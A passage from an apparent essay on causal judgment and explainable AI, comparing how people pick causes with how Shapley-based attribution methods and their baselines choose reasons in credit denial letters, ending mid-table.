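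In a third experiment, a faulty traffic light showed green to both drivers. Agreement averaged 4.24 for Rachel's driving in, 4.58 for her not stopping and 6.13 for the fault in the light. The ratings for the two descriptions of Rachel's behavior again did not differ significantly. She broke no rule this time, so under the categorical claim participants should have denied that her not stopping was a cause, but they didn't clearly do so.

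People reject some absences as causes. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery, in which Susan climbs a rope to the rafters of a gym. Most participants disagreed that she got there because the rope didn't break. Average agreement was 2.73 out of 7, and only 3.06 when the rope was old and worn.

Other researchers have repeatedly found that people see actions as more causal than inactions. In *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) told participants about Ned, whose motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either puts the motor in that position or finds it there and leaves it alone. Across three stories like this one, with 806 participants, agreement that the person's conduct caused the outcome averaged 6.25 for actions and 5.75 for inactions. Clarke's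 second experiment had only about 100 people for each description, so it could easily have missed a difference that small.

One explanation is that actions transmit force and inactions don't. Another is that people mentally undo actions more easily than failures to act, as they did with the two investors. The second explanation predicts that the effect reverses when either of two factors is enough to cause the outcome, as the effect of rarity does. Henne and colleagues found this reversal, which the force explanation doesn't predict. When the boat would have started anyway because the gear was in neutral, the averages were 4.11 for inactions and 2.72 for actions. An experiment with 1,695 people and new stories found both patterns again. However, when the researchers asked people directly which alternatives were relevant, their answers didn't depend on whether the story involved an action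 or an inaction, so there is no direct evidence for the second explanation either.

For the applicant with high balances and a short history, the action effect works against the preference for rare factors. She ran up the balances, whereas her history is short because she didn't open an account sooner. Under the both-rule, rarity favors naming the short history, but the action effect favors naming the balances. Under the either-rule, rarity favors naming the balances, and the action effect favors naming the short history. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

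### Normal absences in working machines

Vaassen uses revolvers as counterexamples to the norm-based accounts. Firing one involves double prevention, because pulling the trigger prevents the sear from preventing the shot. It is normal for the sear not to block the hammer, since most guns are uncocked most of the time and a working sear moves aside when someone pulls the trigger. The categorical claim therefore implies that the sear's moving aside is not a cause of the shot, which leaves a gap in the causal chain between trigger and bullet.

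McGrath's version works for this revolver. If the gun hadn't fired, the normal reason would be that nobody pulled the trigger and the sear held the hammer back, so the sear is a normal preventer. But in a double-action revolver, pulling the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, so the sear can prevent a shot only if the mechanism malfunctions. The sear in such a revolver is therefore not a normal preventer, although its moving aside still seems to cause the shot.

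A defender could say that some steps in a causal chain are not themselves causes. Vaassen notes some evidence for this, and accepts that people might turn out not to count the sear's moving aside as a cause.

Norms may also matter less to people's causal judgments than the omission experiments suggest. Henne (2019), in *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, had participants consider a whole set of alternatives instead of one. Whether the omission broke a norm then no longer affected their judgments. This suggests that norms influence people mainly by bringing a particular alternative to mind.

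Lending software is more like the revolver than the neighbor. Suppose a program rejects every application without a bank reference on file. It will reject an applicant who lacks one even if few people have one and nobody is required to. An account of how the program works has to include the missing reference, whether or not it is abnormal to lack one.

### How a missing value gets its score

Feature attribution can hide such an absence. Lundberg and Lee require that a "missing" input gets a score of zero, where "missing" means that the software has switched the input off, not that the applicant lacks something. But Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out that the standard baseline sets every input to zero. If a column contains 1 for applicants with a bank reference and 0 for those without, the lack of a reference always scores zero against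 that baseline.

Suppose a lender gives half a point for each month of credit history, and applicants have 80 months on average. An applicant with no credit file gets no points. The lender could record her history in a single column as 0 months, or it could fill the blank with the average of 80 months and add a second column, "no file", that takes off 40 points. Her total is the same either way, and so is the decision. Because the score is a sum of points, each Shapley value is again the difference in points from the baseline.

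| Baseline | One column: months | Two columns: months | Two columns: "no file" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every column at zero | 0 | +40 | −40 |
| Applicant with 10 months | −5 | +35 | −40 |
| Applicant with 80 months | −40 | 0 | −40 |

With one column, her lack of history scores zero, slightly below zero or far below zero, depending on the baseline. With two columns, "no file" always scores −40, but in the first two rows she also gets a positive score for a history she doesn't have. A lender that took its reasons from the most negative scores could therefore list her missing history first or leave it out, without changing its rule.

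### Listing what had to be absent

Another approach looks for absences directly. Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for a symptom whose absence helps settle a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their method searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change the model's answer. In simplified form, it minimizes:

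c × f(x + δ) + β × Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ²

x is the original input and δ is what the method adds to it. The value of f is low when a different answer scores higher than the original one. The other two terms keep the additions few and small, and c and β set the balance between the terms. The additions the method finds are the pertinent negatives, because the original answer depended on their absence.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on 45 invoices that a model had classified by risk of fraud. Experts accepted its pertinent negatives 94.7% of the time. For one high-risk invoice, the pertinent negatives were the vendor's lack of registration with the company and lack of a business identification number. The approval rate is encouraging, but the experts weren't shown pertinent negatives from any other method for comparison.

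A black pixel can stand for absence in an image of a handwritten digit, but absence is harder to define in a loan application. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, recommend that users choose a "base value" for each input, the value that carries the least information. If users don't choose one, the method uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. A pertinent negative cannot move any input closer to its base value.

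This causes trouble for someone new to credit. If the base value is the median history of 80 months and she has none, she is 80 months away from it. The method can then consider a longer history only if it is at least 160 months. Even if 24 months would have got her the loan, the method couldn't report that. A base value of zero would solve the problem, but someone has to choose it.

The method's output can also consist mostly of things that aren't absences. For a rejected application in a German credit dataset, it found that the lender's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had more money in a checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. Only the money was something the applicant lacked. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change that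 would alter the decision. If so, pertinent negatives share the problems of other advice to applicants, such as recommending changes the applicants can't make.

More recent work looks for absences inside the model. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a model may recognize an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. Standard attribution can't show this on a picture of a setter, because there is no spaniel snout to highlight. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the scores for "setter" on pictures of other dogs, where a spaniel's snout should get a negative score.

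Hesse and colleagues tested for such neurons by pasting small patches into the images that activated each neuron most strongly. In one widely used model, average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it suppressed the neuron.

The researchers also trained a model on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colorful patch beside it. An existing correction discouraged the model from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but the model still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When they put patches beside malignant lesions instead, the model identified only 17% of them correctly. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%, which is still poor.

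These experiments used only images, but a lender could try something similar by computing the scores for "deny" on the files of applicants who do have a bank reference. If the reference gets a negative score in those files, its absence probably counts toward denial in others. This could also help uncover bias, since a model that ignores foreign addresses might still penalize recent immigrants for having no domestic loans.

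### What "insufficient history" tells a newcomer

"Insufficient credit experience" could mean that the applicant has no accounts, that her accounts are too new, or that the lender doesn't count the kind she has. The CFPB's rule against choosing the closest reason on a checklist when none is accurate removes some of this ambiguity. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions can't write "insufficient credit references". But the lender doesn't have to say how many references would be enough. In the sample letter, the lender tells the applicant that she scored poorly "compared with other applicants" but doesn't identify them.

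"Insufficient" also implies that she fell short of a standard. The clearest one is the lender's own requirement, which she may never have seen. She broke no law or promise by not borrowing earlier, and a short credit history may be normal at her age.

On McGrath's account, the applicant's short credit history can be a cause of the denial even if she did nothing wrong, because having a longer one is a normal way to avoid being turned down. Henne reserves the word "omission" for absences that violate a norm, and the letter could make her lack of history sound like an omission. In the experiments, people were more willing to call an omission a cause when someone had a duty to act. If readers also infer a duty from a stated cause, she may conclude that she *should* have borrowed sooner. If the letter said "We require 24 months of credit history, and your file shows none," she would know what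 the standard is and that it is the lender's.

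## Attribution baselines as standards of what is normal

The CFPB's sample letter doesn't identify the other applicants with whom the lender compared the recipient. A lender that computes Shapley values has to choose a comparison, because the calculation requires a baseline. The baseline can be one reference case, the whole population of applicants, or a selected group.

### The both-rule against different baselines

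The table shows how the choice changes the scores under the both-rule for the applicant with high balances (U) and a short history (H).

| Baseline | U | H |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Her approved sister, with high balances and a long history | 0 | 1 |
| Her approved cousin, with low balances and a short history | 1 | 0 |
| All applicants | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The first three rows each use a single reference case. U drops out of the comparison with her sister because they match on U, and H drops out of the comparison with her cousin.

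The last row is an average of such comparisons. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that when the baseline is a group, an input's score is the average of its scores against each member. Of 100 typical applicants, 54 have neither factor, 36 are like the sister and 6 are like the cousin. The lender also turns down the other 4, so both inputs score zero against them.

- U: 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.33
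- H: 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.63

The two scores add up to 0.96, the difference between her denial, which counts as 1, and the population's expected denial of 0.04.

The rarer factor now leads, as it does in human judgment, although the rule treats the two factors alike. When they are independent, the general formula is:

score of H = ½ × (1 − P(H)) × (1 + P(U))

H scores higher when it is rarer (abnormal inflation) and lower when U is rarer (causal superseding). If every applicant had a short history, H would score zero, much as people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire.

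The resemblance has limits. In this formula, H gains most from being rare when U is common, whereas Gill and colleagues found that violating a norm raises a factor's rating more when the other factor violates one too. The match in order also holds for the both-rule but not the either-rule.

Attribution methods usually compare the applicant with a population. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that the most widely used SHAP packages fill in the missing inputs from the population and ignore any correlation with the applicant's own values. Many SHAP users therefore apply a statistical norm, perhaps without having chosen it.

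### Integrated gradients and the search for a neutral baseline

Integrated gradients, a method for models whose output changes smoothly, needs a baseline too. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and scores each one as follows:

score = (applicant's value − baseline value) × average slope of the output along the line

The slope is how fast the output changes with that input alone. To apply this to the both-rule, we let U and H take any value between 0 and 1 and keep the formula U × H. If we start from an applicant with neither factor, each input gets a score of 0.50. If we start from the average applicant, with U = 0.4 and H = 0.1, the average slope for U is 0.55, so its score is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The score for H is 0.63. These scores match the earlier ones, though the two methods can disagree on more complicated models.

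The baseline can change the signs of attributions as well as their order. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that, for the same model and case, switching the integrated gradients baseline from zeros to averages can reverse the signs of most inputs' attributions.

Some researchers have looked for a neutral baseline that carries no information, such as an all-black image. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral point. An applicant with zero in every column would have no income and no debts, and an average applicant might have 0.4 in a yes-or-no column such as "high balance", a value no real applicant can have.

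Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers don't state which baseline they used, or present their scores as the only correct ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) similarly treats scores from different backgrounds as different quantities, rather than as better and worse estimates of one quantity. This is reasonable, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons can't tell which quantity the lender ranked.

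### References as normal outcomes

Merrick and Taly connect the choice of baseline to norm theory by treating the references as the normal outcomes that people contrast with a surprising one. The person who wants the explanation should choose the references. For example, a student who asks why grading software gave her a B+ probably wants a comparison with work that got an A−, not with every submission.

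They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the Lending Club platform will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for approval under a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, recent accounts contributed 0.11 and the other three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The main reason was the same, but three inputs that had seemed irrelevant could now appear in a letter.

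Merrick and Taly object to some resemblances to human judgment. In another example, a moving company's model recommends hiring only men who are good lifters. Men make up 90% of applicants, and half of all applicants are good lifters. When the model recommends a man who lifts well, the attributions computed with the population baseline are 0.45 for his lifting and 0.05 for his being male. Merrick and Taly call the difference an artifact of the input distribution, because the model treats the two inputs alike.

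They are right if the scores are meant to describe the model, but if the scores are meant to pick out what a person would mention, norm theory predicts the uneven split. The example also shows a danger in copying people's preference for rare factors. The model excludes every woman, but being male looks almost irrelevant because most applicants are men.

A fixed reference population also matches norm theory only loosely, because in that theory the event itself brings the alternatives to mind. A lender usually chooses the population before the applicant applies, and many people in it may have little in common with her.

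Averaging over a varied group of references can also hide an important input. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3 because its positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out, but it had the largest score of any input against more than 60% of the individual references.

### The regulators' two averages

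United States regulators faced the choice of baseline long before SHAP. In 1982 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules on credit denials, issued an interpretation saying that lenders with scoring systems could select their reasons for a denial by picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below a norm. The norm could be the average for all applicants or the average for those whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

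The CFPB took over the rules in 2011 and republished them in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) without adding substantive duties. The current commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, keeps both averages and allows any other method with results "substantially similar to either". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that a 2026 change to the regulation left this guidance intact.

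The two norms can lead to different letters. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives points for two factors, and more points are better.

| | Balances | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Average of applicants at the pass mark | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Shortfall against those at the pass mark | 10 | 18 | 28 |

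Her first reason is her balances under one norm and her history under the other. The commentary allows both answers, as well as a third method that agrees with one of them, even if that method reverses the order given by the other.

Because a scorecard adds up points, each shortfall is also the factor's Shapley value when that group is the baseline. The Federal Reserve in effect approved two such baselines 35 years before Lundberg and Lee named SHAP.

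Comparing her with all applicants, including those the lender turned down, shows where she is weakest, while comparing her with applicants at the pass mark shows how she differs from people who only just got a loan. Neither comparison guarantees useful advice. If she raised her balance score to the general average of 45, she would have 55 points, three short of the average of 58 for applicants at the pass mark.

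### Which approved applicants to compare with

Explaining a credit decision requires Shapley's formula when the model's inputs interact, but not when the model is a scorecard. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of the formula for denials at the bank Wells Fargo. This version compares the applicant with a single approved reference point.

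They describe several options for that point. A common practice is to use the best or nearly the best value of every input, though they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The lender could also use the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, or the closest one she could reach by changing only certain inputs. Their method works with any of these, so it doesn't help the lender choose.

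Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the boundary between approval and denial. The letter has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and one of the regulators' two methods already uses applicants near the pass mark. Such a reference also shows the applicant where she fell short of qualifying, whereas a comparison with an excellent applicant includes shortfalls that wouldn't have mattered to the decision.

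Nair and colleagues note two problems with using the nearest point. The lender has only estimated the boundary from data, and a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. A fixed group of barely approved applicants avoids the second problem.

For the both-rule, we can treat approved applicants with exactly one of the two factors as barely approved, since having the other factor too would have led to denial. Of 100 typical applicants, 42 are in this group, 36 like the sister and 6 like the cousin. Against this group, the short history scores 0.86 and the high balances 0.14, so the rarer factor leads by more than it does against the whole population.

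But "barely approved" can still describe many groups, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found using simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Their model declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each of 2,000 declined applicants with 50 who were barely approved. In one version, they drew the 50 at random from everyone just inside the cutoff, and in the other they used those the model treated as most similar to the declined applicant.

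Switching between the two comparison groups changed the first reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the model's risk estimates with the true risks, which are known in a simulation, changed it for only about 7%. In this test, the choice of comparison group therefore affected the first reason much more than the model's errors did.

One applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. A positive score in the table counts against the applicant.

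| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Members with an account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Members' average use of their credit limit | 53% | 27% |
| Score for overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Score for card debt | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Score for age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Compared with the random group, the applicant stood out for overdue accounts. Everyone in the similar group had those too, so card debt became the first reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Oddly, the second reason in the comparison with the random group was the age of the applicant's credit file, even though the oldest account was more than 24 years old. An old file counted against the applicant because the simulation makes new files less risky when people use a lot of their credit.

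Choosing similar references resembles the way people seem to imagine alternatives that stay close to what happened. But it isn't clearly better for a letter, because it gives less weight to whatever the applicant shares with the people most like them.

In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) argues that the question should determine the baseline. To explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, he uses real records with predictions close to that average. A lender explaining a denial could instead use records close to the cutoff.

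A baseline can match the average prediction and still distort the attribution scores. In Hentschel's test with two inputs, a single artificial reference point and a group of about 100 real records both had exactly the average prediction. The inputs' average scores were 1.68 and −1.62 against the point, but 0.62 and −0.56 against the group. The artificial point distorted the scores because it was unlike most of the data.

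His procedure also selects the same records every time. In a test on handwritten digits, he repeatedly drew random backgrounds of 100 images, and two draws agreed on only about 92% of the ten most important pixels. A lender that drew a new random sample for each letter could therefore give different reasons to two people with identical files.

### Norms that frequencies leave out

A population baseline records what people do, not what they ought to do. In one version of the pen story, only the professors routinely take pens, and they break the rules by doing so. On the day when both the professor and the assistant take one, a baseline of ordinary days gives the assistant a score of 1 and the professor a score of 0, but participants named the professor as the cause.

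The same thing can happen with a lender that denies applicants who have both a missed payment and a short history. Suppose 40% of applicants have missed a payment and 10% have short histories. These are the same figures used for the both-rule, so the missed payment scores 0.33 and the short history 0.63, although most people would probably name the missed payment because it broke an agreement. The short history still scores higher when the baseline includes only approved applicants, because many of them have missed a payment too.

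The lender could instead compare her only with people who have never missed a payment. The missed payment then scores 0.55 and the short history 0.45. Shapley values can therefore reflect a prescriptive norm, but only if someone decides which norm matters and selects a comparison group that complies with it.

### Comparing applicants with their own group

A lender might think it fairer to compare a 21-year-old with other 21-year-olds. If 90% of them have short histories and 40% have high balances, then under the both-rule her balances get an attribution of 0.57 and her history gets 0.07. The letter would then start with her balances, which she can change. It would also hide that the rule counts a short history against almost everyone her age.

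The problem is worse when a model uses group membership directly. Suppose the moving company's model accepted every man and rejected every woman. If we compare a rejected woman with other women, every input scores zero because the other women were rejected too. If we compare her with all applicants, her sex accounts for the entire difference of −0.9. Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress wanted lenders to explain denials partly to discourage discrimination, and a baseline drawn from the applicant's own group could defeat that purpose.

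Comparing everyone with the whole population also introduces a bias, because the largest group has the most influence on what counts as normal. Under the same men-only rule, a man's sex scores only +0.1, since 90% of applicants are men. The rule depends on sex equally for men and women, but the scores make sex seem to matter mainly for women. Kahneman and Miller's example of how people explain odd driving has the same asymmetry.

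A lender could run both comparisons. The 21-year-old's short history scores 0.63 against all applicants and 0.07 against people her age. A large drop like this shows that her group shares the factor and most other applicants don't, which someone checking the rule for discrimination would need to know.

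## Redundant factors and the division of credit

Under the either-rule, the bank turns down any applicant who has high balances or a short history. If an applicant has both, her rejection is overdetermined, meaning that two factors are present and each would have been enough for the outcome. In preemption, one factor brings about the outcome before the other can.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If their rocks hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock gets there first, her throw preempts Billy's, and his rock flies through the space where the bottle was.

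Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, and without Billy's throw, Suzy's would have. The but-for test therefore implies that neither throw was a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain how a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl handles this. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it in some suitably altered situation. Suppose Billy hadn't thrown. The breaking would then have depended on Suzy's throw, so hers is a cause. When the rocks hit together, the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause too, which seems right. (Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this definition with the NESS test, a legal scholar's answer to the same problem.)

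When Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw shouldn't count, but it does if the model has only one equation:

Bottle breaks = max(Suzy throws, Billy throws)

This equation treats the throws alike and leaves out which rock arrived first. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a variable for each hit:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)
- Bottle breaks = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

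To test Billy's throw, we again imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle still breaks, but only because Billy's rock hits it, which didn't actually happen. The definition requires the bottle to break even if we hold such intermediate events fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives, so his throw fails the test. Suzy's throw passes because her rock did hit the bottle.

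Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can show preemption only if it has a variable whose value depends on which factor caused the outcome. In a murder trial with two gunmen, that variable might be the side from which the bullet entered the body.

People seem to treat preemption as a yes-or-no matter. In the collision experiments that Woodward cites, participants gave no credit to the object that arrived second, regardless of frequency. K, the score from the necessity-sufficiency model, doesn't predict this if we apply it to the single equation. Each throw's K then equals its frequency, so Billy's throw scores higher than Suzy's if he throws more often.

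Woodward also discusses experiments by Paul Henne and colleagues about a bet that pays out if either of two basketball players makes a three-point shot. One scores early in the game and the other late, and people say that the early basket won the bet. Henne and colleagues attribute this to a preference for earlier events. Woodward replies that the later basket made no difference, because the bet was already won. The story of Alice and Zoe's computer logins supports him, because the email there required both logins and people who named only one mostly named the later one.

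Courts often tell jurors to use the but-for test, so it matters to them whether people reason that way. For many years, the standard instruction in Californian negligence cases defined a proximate cause partly as one "without which the injury would not have occurred". Spellman and Kincannon (2001), in *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning*, discuss experiments on outcomes with several sufficient causes and conclude that but-for reasoning can't be the basis of all causal judgments. They also review evidence that making a counterfactual judgment can affect a later causal one, so jurors who answer the but-for question first may name a different cause than they otherwise would.

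That conclusion counts against a simple but-for account of how people think. It is less of a problem for K and the correlation model, because both also include situations in which the other sufficient cause is absent.

### Dividing the credit for a denial

Shapley values handle overdetermination by splitting the credit equally. Under the either-rule, switching either input to the applicant's value guarantees a denial. The input that switches first therefore accounts for any change, and the one that switches second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so for any baseline group:

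score of U = score of H = ½ × (share of the baseline group that the lender approves)

The lender approves 54% of all applicants, so against that baseline each factor scores 0.27. If high balances became twice as common, affecting 80% of applicants, the approved share would fall to 18% and both scores would fall to 0.09. The factors would still tie, whereas people tend, perhaps only weakly, to favor the more common one. A lender that needs a first reason has to break the tie in some other way.

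Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure, the degree of responsibility. It depends on how many other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on the one in question. If the smallest such number is k, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. Shapley values also fall as the margin grows, but they divide a fixed total. Against a baseline in which everyone votes against the candidate, each winning vote scores 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second.

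The table compares the two measures for an applicant who has every mark against her that the rule considers. The Shapley baseline is an applicant with none of these marks.

| Rule | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both-rule | U 1/2, H 1/2 | U 1, H 1 |
| Either-rule | U 1/2, H 1/2 | U 1/2, H 1/2 |
| Mixed rule | D 2/3, U 1/6, H 1/6 | D 1/2, U 1/2, H 1/2 |

In the last row, the missed payment (D) has the highest Shapley value because it tips the decision in four of the six orders. To find the degrees of responsibility, we start from the actual denial and count the fewest changes to the other factors that would make each factor decisive. The missed payment becomes decisive once we change either the balances or the history, and the balances and the history each become decisive once we remove the missed payment. Each factor needs only one change, so all three score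 1/2.

Shapley values measure how often an input changes the decision as we replace the baseline values with the applicant's. Degree of responsibility measures how close a factor came to being decisive, regardless of how many ways it could have become decisive.

Each measure leaves out something the applicant might want to know. Under the mixed rule, she can get the loan only by clearing the missed payment and also fixing her balances or her history. The missed payment is part of both solutions, but only the Shapley values rank it first. However, the Shapley values are identical under the both-rule and the either-rule, while the degrees of responsibility show that she needs one change to get the loan under the first and two under the second.

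### Copies of the same column

Redundancy can also arise in the data, when two columns record nearly the same fact. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs that always match. Each is 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second. For someone with a 1 in both columns, the output is 1. The average output across the population is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two inputs.

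Two versions of the Shapley value divide it differently:

- The conditional version fills in the missing inputs using only people who match the applicant on the inputs already known. Learning the ignored copy reveals the other input, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. The copy gets 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 1/4. The input that the model uses also gets 1/4.
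- The marginal version fills in the missing inputs from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. Changing the copy then never changes the output, so it scores 0, and the input that the model uses scores 1/2.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version. They argue that the inputs cause the model's output, so we should ask what happens when we set one input and leave the others alone. This requires no theory of how the facts behind the inputs affect each other.

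The conditional version can mislead in real data too. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, yet the conditional version gave body mass index high importance because body mass index correlates with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference. Sundararajan and Najmi point out a further problem that arises when the calculation uses training records directly. If nobody else shares any of the applicant's exact values, fixing any one input leaves only her own record. Every input then gets the same score, whatever the model does.

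They also worry about fairness checks. If a lender leaves sex out of its model, the conditional version may still give sex a score, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The score might be useful to an auditor looking for inputs that stand in for sex, but it would be a poor reason to give in a letter, which must name factors the lender actually used.

The marginal version has its own problem, since it can create applicants who couldn't exist. If a lender's data includes card use for each month and the yearly average, this version may pair very high use in every month with a low yearly average. The score then depends on the model's output for such an applicant.

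Neither version prevents near-copies from sharing credit when the model uses all of them. Suppose a scorecard takes off 36 points for an applicant's heavy card use, 12 for each of three similar measures. She also loses 20 points for her short history, 15 for recent inquiries, 14 for her income and 13 for time at her address. Card use lowered her score the most, but its three measures rank fifth, sixth and seventh, so a letter giving the top four reasons wouldn't mention it.

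The result also depends on how the lender trained its model. Some training methods spread the weight across near-copies, while others put almost all of it on one. Two equally accurate models could therefore produce different first reasons for the same applicant. The simplest remedy is to group the near-copies and score them together, but this requires someone to identify them.

Two recent papers address redundancy through the scores themselves. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. Once we know the third, the other two add no information about the outcome, but they can still have positive Shapley values. The paper therefore proposes replacing the Shapley average with a measure aimed at this kind of redundancy. But scoring each input only by what it adds once we know all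 the others would go too far, because two exact copies would both get zero. The but-for test fails in the same way for Suzy and Billy.

*TempShap* (2026) tests attribution methods on two equally noisy copies of a signal, along with six irrelevant inputs. It compares the credit each method gives the pair with what the model loses when both copies are missing. When the copies were highly correlated, one method gave the pair about the right amount of credit. When they were only weakly correlated (0.20), that method no longer differed from the alternative. The test used forecasts with a known answer, so it doesn't show how the method would rank reasons for a loan denial.

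### Adding causal knowledge

Several researchers have tried to improve Shapley values by accounting for how the inputs affect one another. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first infers a causal graph from the data, showing which variables influence which. When it fixes some inputs, it fills in the others according to this graph, which is meant to avoid impossible combinations. It then weights each input's score by the input's estimated effect on the outcome and rescales the scores so that they still add up to the correct total. In tests on synthetic and real data, this lowered the scores of inputs that were merely correlated with the outcome.

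Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data alone generally can't reveal the causal structure, so someone has to supply it. In their main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. They assume this relation:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

We would expect a glucose reading of 125 from a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, or from a diabetic patient who ate none. A big breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation of a high reading. Ordinary Shapley values give the breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version treats the glucose level as set by intervention instead of observed. This breaks the link, so the breakfast scores zero. They report that scores also vanished or reversed in other synthetic data and in a real dataset.

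Zero is the right score for breakfast if we want to know what causes diabetes. But a model that predicts diabetes from glucose and breakfast should use breakfast, and a patient who asks why the model gave her a low risk should be told about its role. Ng and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it gives a score of zero to any input with no causal path to the outcome. Suppose a lender's model takes off points for applying late at night. The hour may have no effect on whether people repay, but if an applicant was denied a loan because of it, the lender should include that reason in her rejection letter.

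Causal knowledge can also bring in factors that the model doesn't use. Suppose an applicant is denied credit after losing her job and running up her card balances as a result, and the lender's model uses only the balances. A causal version of the Shapley value may attribute part of the denial to the job loss. That could help explain how she came to be denied, but the lender never considered her job.

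### Decisions made in stages

A lender usually knows more about the causal structure of its own procedure than about its applicants' lives. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, show why this matters with an invented bank that rejects all women and checks credit only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected.

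A bank turns down all women without checking their credit, and checks the credit of men. It turns down Alice, whose credit is bad. The but-for test finds no cause, because changing only her sex or only her credit would not have got her the loan. We can find a cause by holding fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check and imagining her as a man. She would then get the loan, so her sex was a cause. Her credit isn't a cause, whichever facts we hold fixed.

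This bank approves only men with good credit. A second bank could put sex and credit into a single formula that denies anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. Both banks would make the same decision about every possible applicant, but at the first Alice's sex preempts her credit, while at the second her sex and credit overdetermine her denial. No method that uses only inputs and decisions can distinguish the banks. A static formula therefore can't contain preemption, but a staged process can if there is a record of which steps took place.

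Urbaniak and colleagues also make the bank's behavior partly random. The bank now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, rejects everyone it doesn't check, and sometimes overrides the result of a check. The table shows the scores for Alice's denial.

| Method | Sex | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
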